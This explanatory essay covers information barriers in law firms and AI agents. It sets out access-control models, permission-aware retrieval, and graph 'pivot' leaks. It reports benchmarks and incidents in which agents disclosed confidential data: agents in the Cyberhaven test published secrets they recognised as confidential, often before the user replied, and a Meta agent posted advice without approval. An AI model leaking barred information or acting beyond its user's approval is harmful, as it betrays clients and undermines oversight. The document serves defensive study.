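The model represents each matter as a dataset and the auction as a conflict class. Once Ana opens Matter A, the system denies her access to Matter B, and Ben loses access to Matter A once he opens Matter B. Chloe can open either matter until she has opened one, after which the system denies her access to the other.

The partner can open only one of the two files, and the rules have no way to record the bidders' consent. The firm could let the partner in by putting the matters in separate classes, but then the rules would no longer stop Ana and Ben from opening each other's files. After reading both files, the partner also could not write to either, even to save a letter of advice.

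The write rule has the same effect on anyone with two clients, even if the clients' interests don't conflict. If Ana also handles a lease for a supermarket chain, she can't write in either file once she has read both. Sandhu (1992) criticises the model in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* because a person who has read one dataset can write only to that dataset, and a person who has read two can't write at all. He considers this unacceptable for any system that is more than a read-only store. Ana could not even save a sanitised note, because the sanitised dataset is separate from those she has read. So somebody exempt from the rules has to produce all the sanitised information.

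An AI system that serves the whole firm would conflict with these rules before anyone asked it a question, because the indexing software behind RAG reads every document in the store and writes the results to a database. If that software counts as a user, the read rule bars it from the second bidder's file. Even in a firm with no conflicts, the write rule would stop it from building the database once it had read a second client's documents. A firm that builds such an index has in effect trusted the indexing software and exempted it from the rules.

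Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the write rule too strict. He relaxed it and let the conflicts change over time, so that extra barriers block the indirect routes the old rule had blocked.

### Sandhu separates the person from the program

Sandhu's own diagnosis was that Brewer and Nash had treated the human user and the software working for that user as the same thing. He separates three things:

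- A user is a human being with exactly one identity in the system.
- A principal is that user in one capacity. Jane Doe might sign in as JDoe.Red to work on project Red and as JDoe.Blue to work on project Blue.
- A subject is a running program, which has the rights of the principal that started it.

Sandhu applies the write restriction to each program and leaves the human free to work for several clients. He points out that a firm has to trust its consultants anyway, since a dishonest one can leak secrets without a computer, for example by phoning a newspaper, but it has no such reason to trust their software.

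His labels have one slot for each conflict class. Suppose the first class contains banks and the second contains oil companies. The label [1, –] marks information about bank 1 and no oil company, and [1, 2] marks a document that combines bank 1 with oil company 2. One label dominates another if it matches every slot that the other has filled in. The system works like this:

1. A new user starts with an empty label, [–, –].
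2. As the user reads about companies, their label fills up. It never empties again.
3. The system refuses any request that would put two companies in one slot.
4. At each sign-in, the user picks any label that their own label dominates. Every program they start keeps that label until it ends.
5. Programs then follow Bell and LaPadula's two rules. They read only what their label dominates and write only to objects whose labels dominate theirs.

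Ana can now write in both files by signing in for Matter A in the morning and for the supermarket in the afternoon. The programs she runs in the morning can't open the supermarket's file. If she needs to compare the two clients, she can sign in with a combined label, but anything her programs then write must carry that label too, so a colleague who works only for the supermarket can't open it.

In these terms an AI agent is a subject, even though it may seem like a colleague. Ana's reading history should cover what she reads both directly and through the agent, since otherwise she could read one bidder's file herself and the other's through the agent. Brewer and Nash gave the same warning about users who switch programs. The agent's own access should depend on its task. If a planted instruction told her morning agent to copy Bidder A's price limit into the supermarket's file, the write rule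 would block the copy, just as it blocks a Trojan horse.

But each subject needs a single label that stays fixed while it runs, and no permissible label fits one long-running agent that answers Ana and Ben in turn from both files. Combining the two files falls under step 3, and Sandhu assigns the combination to a special top label that no program may have. The system would also deny the partner access to the second bidder's file, whatever the clients had agreed.

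Sandhu concluded, contrary to Brewer and Nash, that the barrier is an ordinary case of Bell and LaPadula's approach. He is right about the programs, but the history that Brewer and Nash insisted on remains in the user's label, which fills up over time. Sandhu later proved that role-based access control can also enforce lattice labels of this general kind, provided that the roles form a hierarchy and carry constraints. A firm that already uses roles may therefore be able to keep them, but a plain table of roles and members isn't enough.

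### Whose authority is the program using?

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting information. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. They give the military's need-to-know rule as an example. An AI assistant that works with all of the partner's permissions violates least privilege whenever its task concerns only one bidder.

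Complete mediation means the system checks authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since. If Ana leaves Matter A at noon, a search tool shouldn't still be using the permissions it looked up for her at nine.

Agents make both principles harder to apply. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent can choose among several plans that need different permissions, and that one action may trigger effects in other tools and services. Nobody can determine the smallest set of permissions a job needs before knowing how the agent will do it.

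A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy calls the account "a nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could save statistics about its own use. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

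The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy thought that checking file names was hopeless, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had a legitimate reason to write there. He proposed capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify an object and carry the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, which they could do only if they already held one. Hardy's employer sold an operating system built on capabilities, but the flaw he describes doesn't depend on capabilities being the right fix.

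An AI assistant that signs in to the document store with its own powerful account is in the compiler's position. If Ben asks it for the other bidder's letter of advice, the store receives the request from an account that is allowed to open every document.

### Confinement and noninterference

An assistant that has only the files it should have could still pass on what it reads. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can give data to somebody else's program and be sure the program won't pass it to anyone else. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

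The first route on Lampson's list is memory. A program that remembers can collect one caller's data and pass it on later, so a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Also forbidding it to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but few useful programs could work that way. His practical version lets it call programs that the customer trusts and requires any others it calls to be confined too. An agent that keeps notes between tasks breaks the rule about memory, and one that passes work to an outside service follows the rule about calls only if that service is trusted or confined.

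Lampson sorted the remaining routes into three kinds. Storage includes any file that the program can write and an outsider can read. A legitimate channel is an output that somebody is supposed to receive, such as the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A covert channel is something nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

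Goguen and Meseguer, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), avoided the need for such a list by defining security through its result. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group later sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the definition for a machine that starts in state *s*₀ and then processes a sequence of actions α. Each action *a* comes from a security domain, dom(*a*), such as the team on Matter A, and a policy lays down which domains may affect which. The function purge(α, *v*) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not affect domain *v*. The system is secure if, for every α and every *a*:

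output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, dom(*a*))), *a*)

Here run gives the state that the machine reaches after a sequence of actions, and output gives the response to *a* in that state. If *a* is a search by Ben, the left side is the response he gets, and the right side is the response he would have got if the team on Matter A had never used the system. If Ana saves a note and Ben's search then reports one hidden result, the system fails the test, even though Ben has not opened any document.

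Citigroup's order to its trader would also fail, whether or not he guessed the secret, because he would not have received the order without the bankers' work on the bid.

No firm could operate under a rule that strict, because restricted lists and conflict checks are designed to carry some information across the barrier. Rushby describes policies in which information may go from one domain to another only through a trusted intermediary. The partner is such an intermediary between the two bidders, and so is a compliance officer who approves a wall-crossing. One can prove mathematically that no information bypasses the partner, but must assume that the partner is discreet.

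The definition also needs adjusting for language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Ben might get two different answers to the same question by chance, so a test would have to compare how likely each answer is with and without Matter A.

### What the models leave out

The models are best at controlling access. Under complete mediation, with one account per person, Virtu's traders could not have opened the customers' database unless somebody had authorised them individually. This protection depends on the one-account rule, which no model can enforce. Brewer and Nash's table has only one row for a shared login, however many people use it. Sandhu admits that only good administration can guarantee that each person has a single identity.

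Brewer and Nash's rules also need to be combined with an ordinary access list, because on their own they would let any lawyer at the firm read one bidder's file, as long as that lawyer never opened the other bidder's. Sandhu assumes that the usual controls, such as a manager's decision about who works on what, operate on top of his model.

The models account for human memory only by assuming that anyone who has opened a file will always know its contents. This is a sensible approach to KPMG's difficulty, and in one respect it is stricter than Laddie's order in the Robson Rhodes case, which expired with the lawsuits. But Brewer and Nash count only what a user has opened on the computer, so a lawyer who arrives from another firm starts with no recorded access. Sandhu suggests giving such a person a label that reflects what they already know, which requires someone to ask them and rely on their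 answer.

Conversation is missing altogether. None of the unrecorded talk that worried the SEC's examiners in 2012 would appear in anyone's table.

The models also don't account for intent. The American duty concerns misuse, and likewise the partner may know Bidder B's limit as long as they don't use it for Bidder A. An access rule can register that the partner opened the file, but not what they had in mind when they advised Bidder A to raise its offer.

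The models also start with no files read and with conflicts already sorted into classes. Freshfields' trouble began when a new client created a conflict with a retailer whose business many of the firm's lawyers already knew. Brewer and Nash's table could have shown which lawyers had opened the retailer's files, but it could not have made them forget what they had read.

Engineers find proof difficult for the same reason Robson Rhodes did. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement" because the designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

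Some of these gaps are smaller for software than for people. An agent's notes are files, which a system can label or delete, and its messages to other programs pass through channels that a system can check.

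## Is it enough to show the AI only what its user may read?

A language model can't repeat a document it has never received, so the most direct way to keep Ben's notes out of Ana's answers is to remove them before the model starts writing. Permission-aware retrieval does this by searching for documents and giving the model only those that the requesting user may open.

Other safeguards don't replace permission-aware retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works on attacking and defending RAG systems. It notes that training a model to behave well, or detecting planted instructions, does not by itself stop anyone from extracting private documents. But permission-aware retrieval repeats any errors in the permissions it copies, and even accurate permissions are too broad for the supervising partner.

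### Filtering a search

In outline, the method adds an access check to ordinary RAG:

1. When the indexing software cuts a document into passages, it copies the document's access list, or its matter number, onto every passage.
2. Ana signs in and asks a question. The system looks up which groups and roles she belongs to.
3. The system searches for passages close in meaning to her question, and uses the copied lists to exclude those she may not open.
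4. Only the remaining passages go into the model's context.

In the third step, designers can filter before or after the search, and the order affects speed and quality. Comparing a question with every passage in a large store is slow, so most systems use an approximate index. A common one, HNSW, links each passage's vector to some of its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the question and keeps a queue of the best candidates so far. It is fast but can miss some of the closest passages. Engineers measure this by recall, the share of the closest permitted passages that the search finds.

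A system that filters after searching looks through everyone's documents and then discards the ones Ana may not open. Suppose she may open 4% of the store, and her passages are spread evenly among the rest. The ten passages closest to her question will most likely include none of hers, so the search has to collect more candidates. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) estimates that the queue of candidates has to grow by the ratio of all the passages in the index to those the user may open. For Ana that ratio is 25, so a queue of 100 candidates becomes one of 2,500.

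If the designers don't widen the search, Ana gets a worse answer and no sign that anything is missing. Han and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where a search that misses a permitted record could change a treatment decision. In the auction, Ana's assistant might miss the email in which her client lowered its limit.

A narrow search also fails the noninterference test, because Ana's results depend on notes she never sees. Every note that Ben's team files about the target can push one of Ana's own documents out of the queue.

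Filtering first avoids this crowding, because barred passages never take up places in the results. But some of the index's links run through barred passages, and a search that can't use those links may get stuck before it reaches the passages Ana may read. An index called ACORN gives each vector extra links so that the permitted passages stay connected. For a small file, the system may not need links at all, since Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every passage was faster for small groups.

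### Separate indexes

A firm can also build a separate index for each matter or role. Searches are then fast and need little or no filtering, but a document that several roles share takes up space in several indexes.

*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra memory separate search indexes need, using Wikipedia passages and simulated users. One index per role took between 3.5 and 7 times the memory of a single shared index. One index for every combination of roles took up to 408 times the memory, but searches were less than twice as fast as with one index per role.

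Their own system, HoneyBee, groups roles into overlapping indexes within a memory limit. At best, it answered 13.5 times faster than filtering a shared index after the search, using 1.24 times the memory, when searching for 100 passages under hierarchical permissions. With random permissions, searches were only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the memory. Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely, and report searches 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee's when each query uses a single role. Speed is therefore a weak reason for leaving permissions out of the search.

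Separate indexes may need less extra memory in law firms than these experiments suggest. The extra memory comes from shared documents, and most documents in a law firm belong to one matter. Templates and research notes are exceptions, but they could have their own index.

A separate index for each matter also guards against a programmer's mistake. If the system searches only Matter A's index to answer Ana's question, it can't return Ben's notes, even if the programmer forgot the filter. HoneyBee and the newer system don't offer this protection everywhere, because some of their indexes still mix documents a given user may read with documents that user may not, and rely on the filter to separate them.

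### When a second search follows the first

Some systems follow the vector search with a search of a knowledge graph, a network that links each passage to the people, companies and other things it mentions. Suppose the vector search for Ana's question finds an email in her own file that mentions the target company. The system then follows the graph's links from the target to other passages that mention it, including Ben's notes, which are two steps away from Ana's email. If the system checks Ana's permissions only during the vector search, the notes can enter the context.

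Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often barred material reaches the AI's context. One test used 350 ordinary questions and 1,000 documents from four invented organisations, with nothing planted in the documents to cause leaks. With a permission filter and vector search alone, no barred passage got through. With the graph added and no second check, 334 of the 350 questions brought in at least one barred item. On average, 16 of the 110 or so items in the context were barred.

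Real documents leaked less. In 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with its departments as the separate groups, 139 of 200 questions led to leaks. In public company filings, with industries as the groups, 17 of 200 did. Thornton links the difference to how many names the groups had in common. Matters A and B share a target, an auction and a timetable, so their leak rate would probably be closer to that of the Enron emails than that of the filings. Removing the obvious shared names wouldn't prevent leaks, because dates, sums of money and generic business terms also connected documents across groups.

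The graph software in these tests acts as a confused deputy, because it can read everything but works for a user who can't. Thornton's remedy is to recheck permissions for every item the graph search reaches. This stopped every leak in all three collections and added less than a millisecond.

A vendor's assurance that its search respects permissions is incomplete unless the assurance covers every step of the process. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that data can leak at many points. Few of the papers stated explicitly which kind of leak they were trying to prevent.

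### What Microsoft promises

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an organisation's emails, files and chats, using the permissions of the person asking. Microsoft states that Copilot never shows users stored data they can't access, or lets the language model use that data to answer them. If a sensitivity label encrypts a document, the user also needs the right to copy its text for Copilot to use it. A firm can therefore let Ana read a document but stop Copilot from summarising it for her. Microsoft intends the product to work this way, but in 2026 a fault led Copilot to process confidential emails that it should have excluded.

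Administrators use Information Barriers, a feature of Microsoft's compliance suite Purview, to stop chosen groups of staff from communicating or sharing files. Microsoft lists eleven Purview capabilities that Copilot supports, from auditing to encryption, and Information Barriers isn't one of them. The barriers may still work with Copilot. If one takes away Ben's permission to open a site, Copilot should treat the site like anything else he can't open. But a firm should test this or get a clear answer from Microsoft before depending on it.

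Limiting the AI to what its user may read is not enough for Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel where several people can read the reply. It checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. If the partner asked it a question in a channel that Ana reads, the reply could summarise a document from Matter B. Microsoft also warns that Channel Agent doesn't support Information Barriers and might return information that crosses them. Microsoft says the person asking gets a warning and administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't stop another channel's agent from using the reply.

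In a shared channel, the AI's answers reach more than one user, so the safe limit is what every member may read, which could be very little.

### When the permissions are wrong

A filter that follows the access lists accurately will reproduce every mistake in them. In *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?*, iManage, which sells document stores to law firms, says that many organisations leave most documents open to all staff and lock only a handful. This oversharing did limited harm when people had to know about a file before they would look for it. An AI assistant searches everything its user can open, so a question about bidding tactics might bring up a folder that nobody remembered was open. Microsoft offers administrators a weekly assessment that looks for files at risk of oversharing.

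According to iManage, 36% of organisations piloting AI have already had a data leak or compliance issue. iManage sells software to prevent such problems, and the figure combines leaks with every other compliance issue, so it does not measure how often AI systems have crossed an information barrier.

iManage also describes a way in which users undo a correct access list. Some AI products let a lawyer upload documents to a shared workspace, or vault. A lawyer who may read a walled document can put a copy in the vault and then share the vault with a colleague on the other side. The original list still protects the original document, but the colleague can read the copy.

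Permissions also go out of date. The access list stored with each passage is a copy, so someone who leaves a matter can keep searching its file until the index updates, perhaps overnight. When Chloe joins the team, the same delay wastes time without breaching the barrier, because the assistant finds nothing for her until the next day. A system can avoid both problems by checking the document store's current list just before it passes anything to the model, but this requires a lookup for every candidate passage.

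In HoneyBee, moving a person between existing roles changes only a small table that records which indexes to search. But Han and colleagues say that removing a whole role's passages from one large graph can break the graph's links and force a complete rebuild, which is partly why they recommend smaller indexes.

A check at the document store doesn't cover material that has already left it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a saved search result may remain after the user loses access to its source. An agent may also keep working on a delegated subtask after the agent that assigned it has changed the plan.

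A misfiled document is harder to catch, because its permissions look right. If a secretary saves Ben's price memo in Matter A's folder, the memo takes on Matter A's access list, and every filter described so far will let Ana's assistant read it. Thornton changed up to 5% of the sensitivity labels to test the effect of labeling mistakes, and nothing leaked. But the test left each document's owner correct, so it doesn't show that misfiled documents would be safe.

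A person might notice Ben's name on the memo and stop reading. The software could also compare the client names in the text with those in the folder's name, but in this auction the same names appear throughout both files.

iManage's post describes how a reviewer could miss such a mistake. An agent prepares documents for signature, picks up the wrong file and sends it to a lawyer for approval. The lawyer skims it and approves, and it goes to the other side. The example is hypothetical, but it needs no attacker and no fault in the access lists.

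### Whose account does the agent use?

The filter also depends on knowing who is asking. The simplest way to build agent sign-in to the document store is with a service account, which belongs to the software and can usually open whatever any user might need. Requests from this account don't identify the user to the store, so the barrier depends entirely on the agent's own software applying the right filter.

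The agent can instead use delegated access, so that the store applies Ana's permissions to whatever the agent does for her. iManage reports that most agents now inherit the permissions of the person who starts them. This works less well for an agent that starts automatically, for example when somebody marks a document as ready to sign, because it may have no obvious user. A firm can quickly acquire many such agents. One global organisation told iManage that its staff had created thousands of agents within months.

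The agent can also have its own identity, with a grant that specifies the person it works for, the task and the documents it may use. Zhou and Zhang describe digital tokens that carry such limits. An agent that delegates part of its work can narrow a token's permissions but can't add to them. Zhou and Zhang note that the new industry standards for connecting agents to tools cover identity and broad permissions, while narrower limits still come mainly from research systems.

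In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) criticize current agents for having either full access to a service or none, so that an agent asked to add one event to a calendar can also delete the others. AC4A intercepts each request, works out which permission it needs, and lets it through only if the user has already granted that permission. A firm could use the same approach to let an agent read Matter A's correspondence without letting it send anything.

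Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient" for wider security goals. In their example, an agent allowed to see only this week's calendar reads that a meeting is weekly, and so learns something about next week. Their system also relies on whoever grants the permissions to get them right.

Three recent incidents show how much damage the software around a model can cause. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, took a new connector for AI assistants offline after finding a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at another. Users didn't need to do anything improper, because the service they shared had failed to keep customers' data separate.

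Later that year, the security researcher Alex Schapiro reported a flaw in an AI service from Filevine, whose software law firms use to run their cases. Part of the service gave out a credential with administrator rights over a law firm's file store without requiring a login. Filevine fixed the flaw before he published his account in December. A credential that broad bypasses every access list in the store, so even careful separation of the firm's matters would not have protected the files.

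The 2026 incident at Meta was less direct. According to press reports, an employee asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its advice on an internal forum without the employee's approval. When the colleague followed the advice, engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see for about two hours. Limiting what the agent could read wouldn't have prevented this, because someone who could change access permissions acted on its advice.

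### The partner may read both

Suppose the firm has fixed all of this, so the lists are correct and current, every document is in the right folder and the agent works with its user's permissions. The partner asks the agent for advice to Bidder A on its final offer. The search finds both Bidder A's limit and Bidder B's, because both are highly relevant and the partner may read both. The draft for Bidder A may now rely on Bidder B's secret limit, even though the filter worked correctly.

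The remedy is to limit access by task as well as by person. When a system is scoped to the matter rather than just the user, the partner first opens Matter A, and the agent can then open only the Matter A documents that the partner may read, instead of every document the partner may read. This resembles Sandhu's separate sign-ins for separate projects. Pereyra recommends that law firms make the matter a hard security boundary, with settings taken from the firm's existing conflict-checking system. Pereyra's company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the partner's example supports it independently.

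| Situation | Access scoped to the user | Access scoped to the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks about her client's limit | The agent can search Matter A and everything else Ana may open | The agent can search Matter A only |
| The partner drafts advice for Bidder A | The agent can search both bidders' files | The agent can search Matter A only |
| The partner asks which team needs more staff | The agent can compare both files | The agent needs an approved exception |
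| Somebody has saved Ben's memo in Matter A's folder | The agent can find the memo | The agent can find the memo |

Matter scope takes effort to run. Somebody has to decide where to put the many useful documents that belong to no single matter, such as the partner's calendar, emails that discuss two clients and notes on how the firm handled earlier auctions. The partner may also find switching matters tedious and ask for a general assistant that can search everything, which would bring back the original problem. Matter scope also doesn't control what the partner remembers or pastes into a question.

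### What to do when the system can't tell

In any scheme based on matters, some documents will have no matter number, or two, and the system must either let the agent read them or make it skip them. Pereyra writes that document stores have often failed open, granting access in unclear cases and recording it for later review. He thinks this is reasonable for a human reader, who may quickly notice that a document belongs to the wrong matter. For agents he recommends failing closed, so that the agent skips any document it can't place and reports the uncertainty.

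This approach can leave out documents the agent needs. If the email lowering Bidder A's limit arrived without a matter number, the agent would leave it out and might draft a bid the client no longer wanted to make, which in a law firm could be as serious as a leak.

Thornton's experiment shows roughly how much a strict rule can remove. The check rejected every item in the graph that had no owner, including names such as a shared supplier's. Removing these names along with the barred passages cut the average context for ordinary questions from 110 items to 56. Only 16 of the 54 lost items had counted as leaks. Thornton concedes that the check effectively disables searching through shared names, and suggests a finer rule that would record which groups mention each name and apply the check only to the passages. Thornton hasn't tested that rule or measured how much the missing items worsened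 the answers.

Telling Ben about a skipped document could reveal that the firm had another matter about the target. The system could instead report it to filing staff who are allowed to see both matters, and they could correct the label and run the search again. If they are slow, lawyers will press for looser rules.

Some of the partner's work, such as planning the two teams' workloads, needs both files. The firm could approve and record an exception for that planning, much like a wall-crossing. The agent would then have both bidders' papers in its context, perhaps including both price limits, while it drafted an email to one team. A retrieval filter can't help at that point, so whether the other bidder's limit stays secret depends on what the model writes.

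## Can the model be relied on to withhold what it has read?

Suppose the partner uses the approved exception for planning both teams' work and asks the agent to email Ana about next week. The email should include who is free on Tuesday but leave out what Bidder B will pay. An access list can't filter the email this way, because the partner is allowed to read everything in the context and Ana is allowed to receive email from the partner.

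Developers have tried three ways to get a model to withhold what it has read. They can write the rule into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. They can train or adjust the model to follow permissions. Or they can add a second model, often called a guard model, to check incoming questions or outgoing answers.

### Who may hear what

Researchers usually describe the task using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms under which it is shared. Ben may tell the partner Bidder B's limit, but the partner may not tell Ana. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) write in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, that the theory provides the vocabulary for judging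 whether an agent should share something it is technically permitted to share.

ConfAIde (2023), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, was an early test built on this theory. It sorted disclosure problems into tiers and examined how models reasoned about them without access to tools or files. Some of the same researchers later built CIMemories, which measures how improper disclosures add up when a model stores personal facts in persistent memory.

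In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce tested whether AI agents withhold confidential information in business software. They filled two imitation companies' customer databases with invented records and let agents search them. Of the 4,280 test questions, 480 asked for something confidential: another customer's details, internal performance figures, or company knowledge such as unpublished pricing. The agents should have refused all 480. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether they did, and every agent scored close to zero.

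That result is less damning than it looks, because the same benchmark elsewhere rewards agents for giving many of the same internal figures, so a correct refusal depended on who was asking. Prompts about confidentiality raised the scores but often worsened performance on ordinary tasks.

A test that only rewards refusal also can't capture the partner's email, which has to include some things and omit others. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested exactly that. They wrote 125 workplace tasks in which an agent searches someone's emails, chats and meeting notes and then sends a message. Each task normally had four items that the message needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. These are the averages for five of the nine models:

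| Model | Tasks with any sensitive item disclosed | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

Models that included more of the needed information also tended to leak more. Fu and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning didn't solve the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more.

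The most worrying finding for an information barrier is that the models were generally more careful with outsiders than with people inside the company. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 17% of messages to outsiders and 42% of messages to colleagues of similar rank. An ethical wall has to prevent disclosures to colleagues like Ana, and these models were least cautious with colleagues.

The mistakes were also familiar. Fu and colleagues mention that models fail to protect a negotiator's walk-away price. LeadDev describes a test in which an agent negotiating a software renewal sensibly told the vendor about current usage and competitors' prices, but also revealed the company's contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase its need for licences.

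CI-Work has weaknesses. A single model, GPT-5.2, generated the test material, simulated the office software and graded the results. Its grades agreed with those of human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The nine models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't cover the best systems on sale now.

The Korea and Singapore AI Safety Institutes ran a smaller test with 12 realistic tasks and no attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that none of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe.

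### Telling the model the rule

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to state the rule instead of hoping that the model infers it. The test used about 16,000 documents from a hospital-style system with four roles, such as doctor and accountant, each with four levels of permission. The model always received the full passage and had to answer using only the fields that the user's level allowed.

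With no rule in the prompt, two small open models leaked restricted information in about 97% of answers. With the rule added, the rate was 9.0% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Qwen also became worse at giving people information they were allowed to have. Its F1 score, which rewards including the right facts and leaving out wrong ones, fell from 0.77 to 0.54 out of 1.

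The same instruction can work adequately on one model and badly on another of similar size, so a firm that changes models would have to test its prompt again. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models' limited ability to interpret complicated permission structures, and cite OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of role-based permissions in organisations.

### Cyberhaven's marketing report

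In November 2026, the security company Cyberhaven published a test of five models. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), lists them as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1.

Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a set-up in which each agent had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read relevant internal documents, including board papers and customer data, and the sensitive documents were identified as confidential.

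Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, leaked in 57 of their 60 runs and made entire confidential files public in 16. The other two models leaked in 30 of their 40 runs. The agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential and published it anyway.

The agents could also ask a simulated user for permission. The researchers had programmed this user to tell the agents to use their own judgement, so it would not have stopped any leaks. But in 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent hadn't raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. A real supervisor might therefore not have had the chance to say no.

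The two news reports describe the prompt differently. 商傳媒 writes that it included an explicit request for confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. If there was a request, the agents disobeyed an instruction; otherwise, they misjudged what a confidential label meant for a public report.

The 100 runs all repeated one publishing task in one invented company, so 87% isn't the leak rate for office work in general. Human reviewers checked 29 of the runs and confirmed a leak in every one, but agreed with the automated classification in only 26. Cyberhaven sells data protection and launched a product for securing agents on 5 November (Cyberhaven, 2026). It didn't include that product in the experiment, so the test isn't evidence that the product would have helped.

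Even so, this is the most recent evidence, and it is good reason not to let an agent decide for itself what may leave a file. Many of the leaks were facts taken from a document rather than the document itself. A control that checks for confidential files leaving the firm could miss a sales forecast from a board paper if an agent has rewritten it as a sentence.

### Training a model to check permissions

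Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train the model to work through an access decision before it answers:

1. The surrounding system attaches a permission label to each retrieved passage and tool. It puts the user's own labels in the system prompt, which the user can't edit.
2. The model writes down which permissions the question, the passages and the tools require.
3. It writes down which permissions the user holds.
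4. It writes a decision, and then either answers or refuses.

Call the labels on the question, the passages and the tools *C*q, *C*e and *C*g, and the user's labels *C*u. The model should answer only if

*C*q ∪ *C*e ∪ *C*g ⊆ *C*u

The user must hold every label on the list. The training examples include users with the right permissions, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none.

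Li and colleagues tried this on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They added labels to five public datasets, using each document's title as its label in two of them. The trained models refused nearly every question from users without the right permissions. On questions about hazardous science, users with the wrong label got an answer at most 0.27% of the time, even when they used known tricks for getting a model to break its rules. The smallest model did worse against users with no label, answering 6.5% of their questions when they used no trick and 9.1% when they used the most successful one.

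The researchers also tested whether the written steps affect the outcome. When they inserted a false finding of "mismatch" into the steps for a user who had permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. A false "match" would presumably release the answer just as reliably, so a misread label could be enough to cause a leak.

The method relies on labels and doesn't account for purpose, so it fails for the partner, who holds the labels for both matters. A search filter scoped to the user fails for the same reason. The firm could issue only Matter A's label for a task, but then ordinary software could remove Ben's notes before the model reads them. Training a model to withhold information seems more useful when the model learned that information during training, because no search filter can remove it.

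### Steering a model while it writes

PERMIT, which Sun and colleagues compared with the prompt rule, adjusts a model's calculations as it runs, without changing its parameters. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them layer by layer before it picks each word. Sun and colleagues gave a model the same question with and without a statement of the user's permission, and compared the hidden states.

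The differences followed a pattern. Similar permissions shifted the numbers in similar directions, and most of the variation lay in very few of them. In Qwen 2.5, 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. PERMIT learns a small set of directions like these and makes its changes only there. If *h* is the hidden state and *R* is the matrix that picks out the chosen directions, the method computes *z* = *Rh*, changes *z* to *z*′ according to the user's permission, and puts the difference back:

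*h*′ = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*z*′ − *z*)

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α is low, some leaks remain, and when it is high, the model starts to suppress permitted facts along with restricted ones. An α of about 0.5 gave the best balance.

The better of PERMIT's two versions cut Llama's leakage from 9.0% under the prompt rule to 0.0%, and Qwen's from 42.2% to 2.5%, while adding almost no computing time. Llama answered permitted questions about as well as it had with the prompt, and Qwen answered them much better.

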